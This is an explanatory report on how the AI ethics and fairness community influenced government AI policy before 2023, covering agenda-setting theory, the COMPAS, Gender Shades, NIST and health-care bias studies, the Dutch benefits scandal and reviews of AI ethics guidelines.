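# How the AI ethics and fairness community shaped government AI policy before 2023

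## Who were the AI ethics and fairness community, and what is agenda-setting power?

Between about 2014 and 2022, governments in North America and Europe, and international bodies such as the OECD, wrote their first general policies on artificial intelligence (AI). The ethical parts of those policies dealt mostly with bias, privacy, transparency and accountability, which officials grouped under the label "responsible AI" (also "trustworthy" or "ethical" AI). Many of the ideas came from the AI ethics and fairness community, made up of the researchers, advocacy groups and ethicists who worked on these issues in AI systems already in use. They focused on present harms, meaning the harm such systems did to people through, for example, biased decisions, wrongful arrests and intrusive surveillance.

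In the same years, a separate catastrophic-risk community worried that future, more capable AI could cause mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. The policies gave these risks little attention. Displacement is the claim that attention to present harms kept or pushed catastrophic risk off the policy agenda. Testing it requires knowing who these people were, how anyone sets a government's agenda, and which of several quite different meanings of "displacement" is intended.

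### The AI ethics and fairness community

The field's main academic venue began as a one-day workshop, which Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held in Montreal on 12 December 2014 at the machine-learning conference now named NeurIPS. Their abstract, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, presented the workshop as an answer to a White House review of "big data" from earlier that year. The review had warned that automated decisions could discriminate even where nobody intended it, and had asked for more technical expertise to prevent this. The government had therefore named the problem before the workshop met, but influence also ran the other way, since Data & Society, a research institute in New York, had co-hosted one of the review's public events that March. The organisers wanted to know which formal properties make a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories)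 fair, how to remove bias without losing accuracy, and how to test whether existing systems comply with a policy. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who attended, recalled in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), on her blog mathbabe, that as far as she knew nobody was paying attention to such questions when she left her job in 2011 to study them.

By February 2018 the workshop had grown into a conference at New York University called FAT*, which was renamed ACM FAccT in 2020. The organisers expected over 450 attendees in 2018 and listed 17 peer-reviewed papers, with lawyers, social scientists and policymakers on the programme as well as computer scientists. Google and Facebook Research were among the funders. In 2020 the organisers added separate tracks for law and for the social sciences, and sessions for criticism of the field, according to an attendee's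 account, *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020).

In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) coded the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021 by topic. Fairness came up in 69% of them, transparency and accountability in 26% each, and "long-term impact" in 17%. The most common subject under "long-term impact" was trust and disinformation, not catastrophic risk. The accountability papers mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards, and contained little on regulation or how to enforce it. The researchers also surveyed people connected with the conference, who generally thought it had less practical effect than expected. Only 60 of the 918 people they emailed replied, so the survey is weak evidence. Still, papers with so little on regulation are unlikely to have influenced governments on their own.

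Advocacy organisations and policy institutes dealt with officials more directly. Microsoft researcher danah boyd founded Data & Society in 2013. The organisation describes its purpose as using research "to inform and shape policy from the ground up" (*About Us*). Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker started AI Now with a 2016 symposium held jointly with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and opened it as an institute at New York University in November 2017. Computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, whose mission statement includes a promise to "equip advocates with empirical research" (reproduced in Jones 2022, a University of Rochester library guide). In Europe, AlgorithmWatch in Berlin tracked automated decision systems in public use, and the Nuffield Foundation set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in London in 2018 to study data and AI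 in the public interest.

Other members were much older than the field. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was founded in 1920 and came to AI through its work on policing and surveillance. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital-rights groups, was founded in 2002, and Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, in 2009. They brought lawyers, lobbyists and contacts in government, which a new academic conference did not have.

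All of these people studied systems already in use, and they gave priority to the people those systems affected. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace the community to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of technology. They describe its values as broadly egalitarian, with most concern for the people who bear most of the burden.

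The community disagreed about remedies, sometimes sharply. Suppose a police force uses a facial recognition system that misidentifies Black women more often than white men. A technical fairness researcher would measure the gap in error rates and try to close it. A human-rights lawyer at EDRi or the ACLU might reply that a more accurate system is worse, because it makes mass surveillance more effective, and ask for a ban. A critic of corporate power, like many at AI Now, would ask who sold the system, who profits from it, and why a private firm has this much say over policing. Some of those critics distrusted the technical work. One respondent to Laufer and colleagues feared that businesses or politicians would use fairness research to calm the debate.

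### The catastrophic-risk community

The organisations most concerned with catastrophic risk were few, and most of them predated the fairness workshops. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley began in 2000 under another name. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge followed in 2012, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, in 2014. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) describes their central worry as an AI capable enough to rival humanity for control, with goals that conflict with human values. Häggström places himself mostly on this side. Bristow and colleagues find that this community's values are mainly utilitarian, with the aim of protecting the greatest number of people, including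 future generations. They also warn against treating the two communities as opposite camps, since both wanted regulation and neither trusted technology companies to police themselves. Outsiders could miss the difference. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took leave in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI, admitted that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing.

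The main events of the period, for both communities and for governments, came in this order:

| Year | Events |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The White House publishes its big data review (May). Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI (July). Hardt and Barocas hold the first fairness workshop (December). |
| 2015 | FLI publishes an open letter on research into robust and beneficial AI (January). |
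| 2016 | AI Now holds its first symposium (July). The White House publishes *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October). |
| 2017 | FLI publishes the Asilomar AI Principles, which mention catastrophic risk (January). The AI Now Institute opens (November). |
| 2018 | The first FAT* conference meets (February). The European Commission appoints its 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, the AI HLEG (June). |
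| 2019 | The AI HLEG publishes its ethics guidelines (April). OECD countries adopt AI principles (May). |
| 2020 | FAT* becomes ACM FAccT. |
| 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act (April). UNESCO's member states adopt a recommendation on AI ethics (November). |
| 2022 | The White House publishes its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (October). OpenAI releases ChatGPT (November). |

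Most of the policy documents in the table are soft law: principles, guidelines and recommendations that state norms but that no court can enforce.

### How problems reach a government's agenda

Agenda-setting power is the ability to decide which problems officials pay attention to and how they define those problems. Political scientists were studying it long before AI was a policy subject.

The most widely used account of agenda-setting comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises it as dividing policymaking into three streams that run more or less independently. The problem stream holds the issues competing for officials' attention, the policy stream holds ideas and solutions that people inside and outside government have worked out, and the political stream holds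 conditions such as the national mood. An issue gets onto the agenda when the streams join, usually during a brief "policy window" and with help from policy entrepreneurs, who spend time, energy and money promoting a change. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes visible entrepreneurs, such as advocates and lobbyists, from hidden ones, such as academics. By this distinction, the ACLU is a visible entrepreneur and most FAccT researchers are hidden ones.

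In AI policy, the streams might join when reporters show that a court's risk score treats Black defendants worse, researchers already have an audit method to offer, and a new administration has promised action on racial equity.

Timing matters a great deal in this account. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so the solution may have to exist beforehand. Most policy windows close before anyone uses them. A group with an audit method or a draft impact assessment ready therefore has an advantage over a group with only a warning, even if the warning concerns a greater danger. Critics of the framework complain that its users share terms without agreeing on what they mean, and it is easy to find a "window" in hindsight for almost any policy that passed.

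Framing concerns what kind of problem officials think they have. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the programme with a certain outcome was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it, but 22% did when the same outcome was described as "400 people will die".

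Officials could treat the same facial recognition system as a civil-rights problem or as a test of whether their country is keeping up with China.

Entman adds that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. He also cites the sociologist William Gamson's point that a frame becomes especially strong once people encode it in a standard term, because anyone who uses different words risks losing credibility or not being understood. "Trustworthy AI" is a plausible example of such a term. But Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced any reader, and the same caution applies to a policy document full of the community's vocabulary.

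In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people exercise power both in open decisions and by sustaining values and procedures that keep some issues out of public debate. Those who benefit may not be aware of this if nobody has ever seriously challenged their position. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz defined a nondecision as a situation in which prevailing values, rules and power relations stop a grievance from becoming an issue. This differs from deciding not to act, where officials at least consider the matter. The paper's example was a small American town whose school administrators had real complaints but kept quiet because they knew the views of the town's leaders.

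The AI equivalent would be an official who worries about losing control of advanced AI but leaves that worry out of a strategy paper because they expect colleagues to dismiss it as science fiction.

Bachrach and Baratz defined "power" more narrowly than most people do. For them, it requires a conflict of values and a threat of sanctions. When someone complies because a request seems reasonable by their own values, they call the relation authority. By that standard, much of what the AI ethics and fairness community did was not power, since researchers who studied biased software had few sanctions to threaten officials with. Agenda-setting power in the broader sense includes both power and authority, but the distinction matters when judging how much the community influenced policy. Officials who already believed in anti-discrimination law, and only needed to learn that software could violate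 it, might well have acted on present harms without much persuasion.

### Three readings of displacement

Since 2023, the more familiar complaint has been that talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms. Häggström found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from the AI ethics side. The opposite claim, that a focus on present harms took attention away from catastrophic risk, has received less scrutiny, and people who make it can mean at least three things.

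Removal is the narrowest case, in which a draft text mentioned catastrophic risk and someone took it out. In Bachrach and Baratz's terms, this is closer to an ordinary decision than to a nondecision, because the issue did reach the agenda. Showing that it happened would require successive drafts, plus minutes or testimony about who asked for the cut and why. Who asked matters because only an ethicist's cut would be evidence of the community's influence. An ethicist might cut a sentence on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do) as speculation, while a company's representative might cut the same sentence as bad for business.

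Crowding out can happen without such a person. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, argue that every public arena has a finite "carrying capacity", so problems compete for attention. If officials had a fixed number of hours for AI, working on biased hiring software left them less time for loss of control. But those hours may have grown, since Häggström notes that attention to one field can also raise interest in the wider subject and spill over to a neighbouring field. Evidence of crowding out would include counts of hearings, policy documents or staff over time in which catastrophic risk shrinks or stalls as present harms grow, or officials' memories of dropping catastrophic risk to work on present harms. If catastrophic risk had almost no official attention to begin with, though, even a good count that stayed near zero would fit crowding out and indifference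 equally well. Officials were also spending time on job losses, self-driving cars and economic competition.

On the third reading, pre-emption, officials heard about present harms first, and this fixed how they understood AI. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) argues that early framings in a young policy field can harden until alternatives become difficult to introduce. Charlotte Stix coordinated the AI HLEG while writing the paper, so she knew the process first-hand. The paper also names the "arms race" between countries as a rival framing that might harden. In *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), the political scientist Geoffrey Debnam objected that Bachrach and Baratz had confused covert control with general bias in a system. Pre-emption is general bias, which nobody need have intended.

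"First" here has to mean first to give officials a definition they could use, because MIRI, FHI and CSER all existed before the 2014 workshop. Later texts that inherited the earlier categories would support the pre-emption reading. A law that sorts AI by its use, such as hiring or policing, may have no obvious place for a general-purpose system that is dangerous because of what it can do. Records of officials rejecting a proposal on catastrophic risk because it did not fit the existing scheme would be stronger support. The reading would be much weaker if governments, once interested in catastrophic risk, added it to their existing frameworks quickly and with little redrafting.

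## What evidence of present harm did researchers put before policymakers?

Between 2016 and 2019, four studies gave officials measurements of AI systems treating some groups worse than others. They examined a score that predicts reoffending, software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, face recognition, and an algorithm that picks patients for extra care. Each study has weaknesses, and the dispute over the reoffending score led to a mathematical result about the limits of what any fairness rule can achieve. In the Netherlands, a childcare benefits scandal showed how much damage a government could do to its own citizens while looking for fraud.

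### A reoffending score in Florida

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool developed by Northpointe (later equivant), estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2014 US Attorney General Eric Holder warned that risk scores might be bringing bias into the courts, and he asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them. *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica (2016), reported that the commission was not doing so and that a bill in Congress would make such scores compulsory in federal prisons.

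ProPublica's reporters did the study themselves. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) explained that they had used a public-records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial, so the reporters kept the 11,757 pretrial cases and matched them with court records by name and date of birth. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. The reporters counted 5 or more as "higher risk", and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They calculated error rates for the 7,214 people with enough follow-up, most of whom were Black or white:

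| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score (false positives) | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders with a low-risk score (false negatives) | 28% | 48% |
| People with a higher-risk score who did reoffend | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the false positives and false negatives. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated higher risk. As an example, the article compared two people arrested for petty theft. COMPAS rated Brisha Borden, a Black teenager, as high risk and Vernon Prater, an older white man, as low risk. ProPublica reported that Borden faced no new charges, while Prater went to prison for eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics. Northpointe kept its calculations secret,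 so defendants could not find out what had produced their scores.

In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant "unequivocally" rejected the finding of racial bias. It relied on the last row of the table, which shows that a higher-risk score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Three researchers who reanalysed the data for the Crime and Justice Institute, Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp, also found no evidence that the scores predicted differently by race. ProPublica accepted that about 60% of higher-risk defendants in both groups had reoffended, but objected to who was harmed by the wrong predictions in the other 40% of cases.

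Some criticism concerned ProPublica's data. In *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters admitted errors in four of 10,985 records, which did not affect the results. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Barenstein identified a larger mistake. ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorted Northpointe's preferred measure, the share of higher-risk people who reoffended. It barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

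Differences in criminal record did not fully explain why Black defendants in the sample were more likely than white ones to get higher-risk scores. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) compared defendants who had not reoffended. Among them, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, gender, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge. A stricter cutoff for "higher risk", which some critics wanted, also left a large gap.

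### Why ProPublica and the developer could both be right

ProPublica asked how many of the people who did not reoffend had a higher-risk score, while Northpointe asked how many of the people with a higher-risk score reoffended. Chouldechova proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score that satisfies Northpointe's test must have unequal error rates.

Suppose a score flags some people as high risk in two groups of 1,000. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags go on to reoffend, and it flags 60% of reoffenders. By these measures the score performs identically for both groups, even though half of group A reoffends and only 30% of group B does.

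| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with a flag (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone with a flag | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders with a flag | 200 | 120 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 120 ÷ 700 ≈ 17% |

Among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. This can happen even if the score doesn't use race and nobody intends harm.

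Chouldechova's formula gives the general relationship:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The formula comes from counting flagged people as shares of the group. Flagged reoffenders make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of flagged non-reoffenders per flagged reoffender, gives the share of the group that is flagged but does not reoffend. Dividing this share by 1 − p, the share of all non-reoffenders, gives FPR. In the example, PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 for both groups but p differs, so FPR must differ too. The groups can match on all three measures only if they reoffend at the same rate or the score never flags anyone wrongly.

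Policymakers therefore have to decide which inequality to accept. They could leave the example as it is, with flags equally reliable in both groups but more wrongful flags in group A. They could keep flags equally reliable and lower group A's false positive rate to 17%, but then the score would flag only 26% of group A's reoffenders instead of 60%. In the Florida data, Chouldechova estimated that a similar correction would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. Or they could equalise both error rates and accept flags that are less reliable in one group. If group B had group A's error rates, only 39% of its flagged members would reoffend. Chouldechova thought unequal reliability might be the best choice in some cases, since even a small difference in reliability allowed much more equal error rates. One way to make error rates more equal is to set a separate cutoff for each race, but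 that may break anti-discrimination law.

The right choice depends partly on what happens to people who are flagged. If they receive longer sentences, false positives do serious harm. Chouldechova showed that, in this case, the group with the higher reoffending rate would on average receive harsher penalties, even among people who never reoffend. If flagged people instead receive drug treatment or help finding work, a person may be worse off not being flagged.

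The Florida data also recorded arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, the reoffending rates in the data are wrong, and so are the error rates both sides calculated from them. She still opposed abandoning risk scores, because earlier research had found them generally more accurate than professional judgement. A biased score might still be better than a judge's own assessment, and ProPublica did not compare the two.

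### Errors in reading faces

Joy Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru presented the best-known study of face analysis at the first FAT* conference in 2018. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the standard test photographs hid errors, and found that about 80% of the people in one collection and 86% in another had lighter skin. They built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale.

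Taken as a whole, the products looked good, with accuracy between 87.9% and 93.7%. Buolamwini and Gebru then split the results by skin type and gender together:

| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

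Many of the African portraits were of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru tested this on the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included people with both lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's product classified all the men and lighter-skinned women in this group correctly but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women, a difference that image quality could not explain. The cause remained uncertain because the companies did not disclose their training data, and face shape or style of dress might have mattered as well as skin colour.

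*Gender Shades* is limited evidence about policing because it tested software that guesses gender from one photograph, whereas face recognition compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained that people had widely cited such studies against face recognition although the studies had not tested it. At the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, they tested face recognition itself on a far larger scale, using 189 algorithms from 99 developers and 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

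Face recognition produces a false positive when it matches photographs of two different people, and a false negative when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. Grother and colleagues found that false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the best photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people from Eastern Europe. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data mattered, although the NIST team did not test causes. In US mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men.

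The consequences of a false positive depend on how an organisation uses the software. When a phone compares a face with its owner's stored photograph, a false positive lets a stranger unlock it. When police search a database for a suspect, a false positive can lead to a false accusation. Price (2019) reported in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* that false positives were more common for African American women in searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots.

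The industry drew a different lesson from the same report. In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the Security Industry Association, a trade body, said that the most accurate algorithms had "undetectable" differences between groups. This was true of some database-search algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia. A longer report by the Security Industry Association (2020) added that false match rates could stay below 1% even where the differences were large. This is a fair point about ratios, since a rate of 0.1% is a hundred times one of 0.001% and is still small. But it is less reassuring for an agency that runs millions of comparisons, because even a low rate can produce many false matches. US Customs and Border Protection also defended its use of facial recognition, according to HSToday's *CBP Defends Facial Recognition Use After NIST Report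 Finds Bias in Technology*.

Neither side could use the NIST results to predict how many wrongful arrests would follow. NIST did not test surveillance video or pictures from the internet. In many investigations, the software always returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, and an officer chooses among them. The outcome then depends heavily on the officer, and Grother and colleagues cited evidence that people are often bad at this task. Neither face study gives error rates for current software, because *Gender Shades* tested products in April and May 2017 and NIST tested prototypes that developers had submitted by 2019. NIST advised anyone operating a system to measure its accuracy on their own photographs.

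### A health-care algorithm with the wrong target

The systems in Florida and in the face studies made more mistakes about some groups than others. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a system that discriminated against Black patients even though it predicted what it was designed to predict about equally well for Black and white patients. American health systems used it to choose which patients with complex illnesses would get extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year.

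Outside researchers can usually see only what a commercial algorithm produces. Obermeyer and colleagues also had the algorithm's inputs and target, and the patients' later medical records, from one large academic hospital. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients, using data from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their risk score was in the top 3%. At that cutoff, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests showed the same pattern.

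The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted how much each patient would cost, and the developer treated cost as a measure of medical need. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poverty, difficulty reaching a clinic, discrimination and distrust of doctors. Because the algorithm predicted cost accurately, it passed the kind of fairness test that COMPAS's defenders had relied on, but it also reproduced this gap in its estimates of need.

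The most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. A hospital that only changed the algorithm's target should expect a smaller increase. When the researchers trained new versions, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% with cost as the target and 26.7% with chronic conditions. Patients in that group accounted for 16.5% of all costs in the first version but 12.1% in the second, a drawback for a health system trying to save money.

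Doctors made the final decision about who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen patients at random within each risk level. This is a warning for policymakers who see human review as a sufficient safeguard. The study covers one hospital and one algorithm, but predicting cost was standard across the industry, so the same problem probably existed elsewhere.

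### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay their childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. It used a risk-scoring model to help choose which claims to check. In 2020, the Dutch data-protection authority ruled that the tax authority's use of applicants' nationality had been discriminatory. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

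The official figures are still growing. By the end of 2025, the Dutch finance ministry had received 69,577 applications for redress and recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to its progress report on compensation, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). Each of these parents was entitled to at least €30,000, and the average award was €40,418. Officials recognised about 14,740 of them only on a fuller review, after they had failed an initial check. Payments had passed €1.7 billion, according to answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. In a letter to the senate, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the responsible minister acknowledged that the state's actions had caused "ongekend onrecht" (unprecedented injustice).

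Some people now question the scale of the payments. A 2026 letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official publications, acknowledged that reports in the newspaper NRC of possible overcompensation had rightly raised questions in parliament.

The totals include everyone the tax authority wronged, not only the people harmed by its risk model. Officials also applied harsh repayment rules and treated small mistakes as fraud. A fairer model would have spread suspicion more evenly, but families would still have faced ruinous repayment demands. Journalists, members of parliament and the parents' lawyers did most of the work of uncovering the scandal, rather than the AI ethics and fairness community.

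### What made the evidence usable

The American studies reached officials quickly. Washington State's courts posted Larson and colleagues' methodology on their website, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, posted Obermeyer and colleagues' paper for its 2020 PrivacyCon conference. NIST published its face recognition results partly to inform policymakers. The website postings show that officials had access to the studies, but not that the studies changed any decisions. The congressional hearings and city bans on face recognition that followed *Gender Shades* are better evidence of influence.

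Legislators could name Borden and the Dutch parents in speeches or invite them to testify, and public bodies could stop buying COMPAS and the three face-analysis products. Other researchers could repeat the measurements, and ProPublica published its data, so its critics argued from the same records. NIST had published demographic results for one-to-one face matching roughly monthly since 2017, which let officials compare products without relying on the sellers.

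American civil-rights law and European equality and data-protection law already covered many decisions about jobs, public services and policing. So a regulator who learned that software was discriminating could often act without a new statute or a new theory of AI.

This evidence fit existing law imperfectly. The NIST tests identified no victims, and Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the developer of the algorithm they studied. Wrongly guessing someone's gender from a photograph is not obviously illegal, whatever the error rate. The law also seldom specified how much inequality was too much. Chouldechova's formula left that decision to criminal justice policymakers, and Grother and colleagues noted that nobody had formally specified a tolerable difference between groups for any use of biometrics.

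## What did the AI ethics guidelines published by 2019 say?

By April 2019, organisations had published at least 84 sets of ethical principles or guidelines for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected and compared them, and found that 88% had appeared after 2016, the year of ProPublica's COMPAS investigation. Most of the documents shared a few terms, including transparency and fairness, but differed on what those terms required.

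Other researchers reviewed different samples. Together, the reviews give a good picture of what "responsible AI" meant before governments began turning it into law. They are less reliable on how much the guidelines covered advanced AI, because three of the five main reviews had no category for it.

### How Jobin and colleagues counted principles

Companies and ministries usually post guidelines on their own websites, and scholarly databases do not index them. Jobin and colleagues therefore searched in stages. They found 27 usable documents through four web pages that already listed AI principles, 28 more through Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", 17 by following references in the documents they had, and 12 by watching for new ones until 23 April 2019. To qualify, a document had to come from an institution, refer to AI in its title or description, and take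 a moral position on what people should do. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, so the review missed anything available only in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish.

One researcher tagged every relevant passage. Two researchers then sorted the 1,180 tags that concerned ethical principles into eleven groups:

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Examples of terms counted under it |
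|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | bias, discrimination, equality, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal information |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | well-being, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice |
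| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents. The counts record whether an author mentioned a principle, but not how much weight the author gave it. A company that used the word "fair" once counts the same as a human-rights group that wrote almost entirely about fairness.

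There was also less agreement than the table suggests. Nearly everyone wanted transparency, but some authors wanted organisations to disclose their source code, while others wanted them to disclose how they used data or the limits of their systems. Data-protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits, whereas companies mostly proposed technical solutions. When authors explained what they meant by harm, they usually meant discrimination, invasion of privacy or physical injury. Some remedies also conflicted with each other. For instance, developers may need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, but people who gain more control over their personal data may refuse to supply it.

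### Who wrote the guidelines

Companies issued 19 of the 84 documents and government agencies 18. Academic and research institutions issued nine, international bodies eight, and non-profit organisations and professional associations seven each. Alliances of companies issued four. The other 12 included one from a federation of trade unions, one from a political party and several with mixed or unclear authorship. The United States accounted for 20 documents and the United Kingdom for 14, together 40% of the total. Africa and South America were represented only through documents written by international organisations.

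Non-profits issued fewer than one document in ten, and companies issued almost three times as many, which makes it harder to argue that civil society set the terms of AI policy. But the non-profit category is narrow. Going by the issuers' names, at least nine of the 84 documents came from the AI ethics and fairness community: three annual reports from AI Now, and one document each from Data & Society, the fairness workshop founded by Hardt and Barocas, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Public Voice coalition, Access Now with Amnesty International, and Privacy International with Article 19.

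*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022), a larger review of 200 documents, also found a larger share from civil society. It attributed 17% of the documents to civil-society organisations, 16% to non-profits, and 24% each to governments and companies.

Knowing who issued a document doesn't reveal much about where its ideas came from. AI Now's first report and the fairness workshop's principles for accountable algorithms both date from 2016. Google and SAP published their principles in 2018, the busiest year in the sample of Corrêa and colleagues, with 61 of the 200 documents. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that scandals prompted this increase, among them the COMPAS investigation, the first death caused by an Uber self-driving car and Cambridge Analytica's use of personal data for political advertising. They think companies saw demands for regulation coming and quickly offered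 to regulate themselves. If that is right, many company guidelines were a response to critics, though the dates are only consistent with this explanation and don't prove it.

Other parts of the vocabulary were older than the community. In 2011, three years before the first fairness workshop, a British research council published principles of robotics that covered openness towards users and human responsibility for machines. Data-protection authorities in Britain, France, Norway and Singapore also issued guidelines, and they would have pressed for privacy even without fairness research. Beneficence and non-maleficence come from medical ethics.

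The community's influence shows most clearly in what different kinds of author emphasised. Corrêa and colleagues found that fairness was the main concern of civil-society organisations, appearing in 88.2% of their documents. Companies most often advocated reliability (87.5%), and governments transparency (89.5%). Jobin and colleagues noticed that companies wrote about discrimination much less than about fairness or bias. Companies seem to have accepted the community's topic but chosen milder words for it, since "discrimination" is a legal wrong with a victim, while "bias" can be a fault that an engineer repairs.

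Access Now and Amnesty International based their 2018 Toronto Declaration on international human-rights law. The Declaration explained at length what counts as discrimination under that law, while most other guidelines used the word without explaining it. It also called for organisations to disclose their use of AI and accept audits, and for people to have a remedy when a system violated their rights. A company could endorse fairness in general without accepting any of these duties.

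Of the 84 documents, 24 were rules that organisations had written for their own staff or members, and only ten specifically addressed the public sector. Many company guidelines were therefore not aimed directly at governments, although Hagendorff (2020) argues in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* that they served to persuade legislators that new laws were unnecessary.

### What the reviews found about advanced AI

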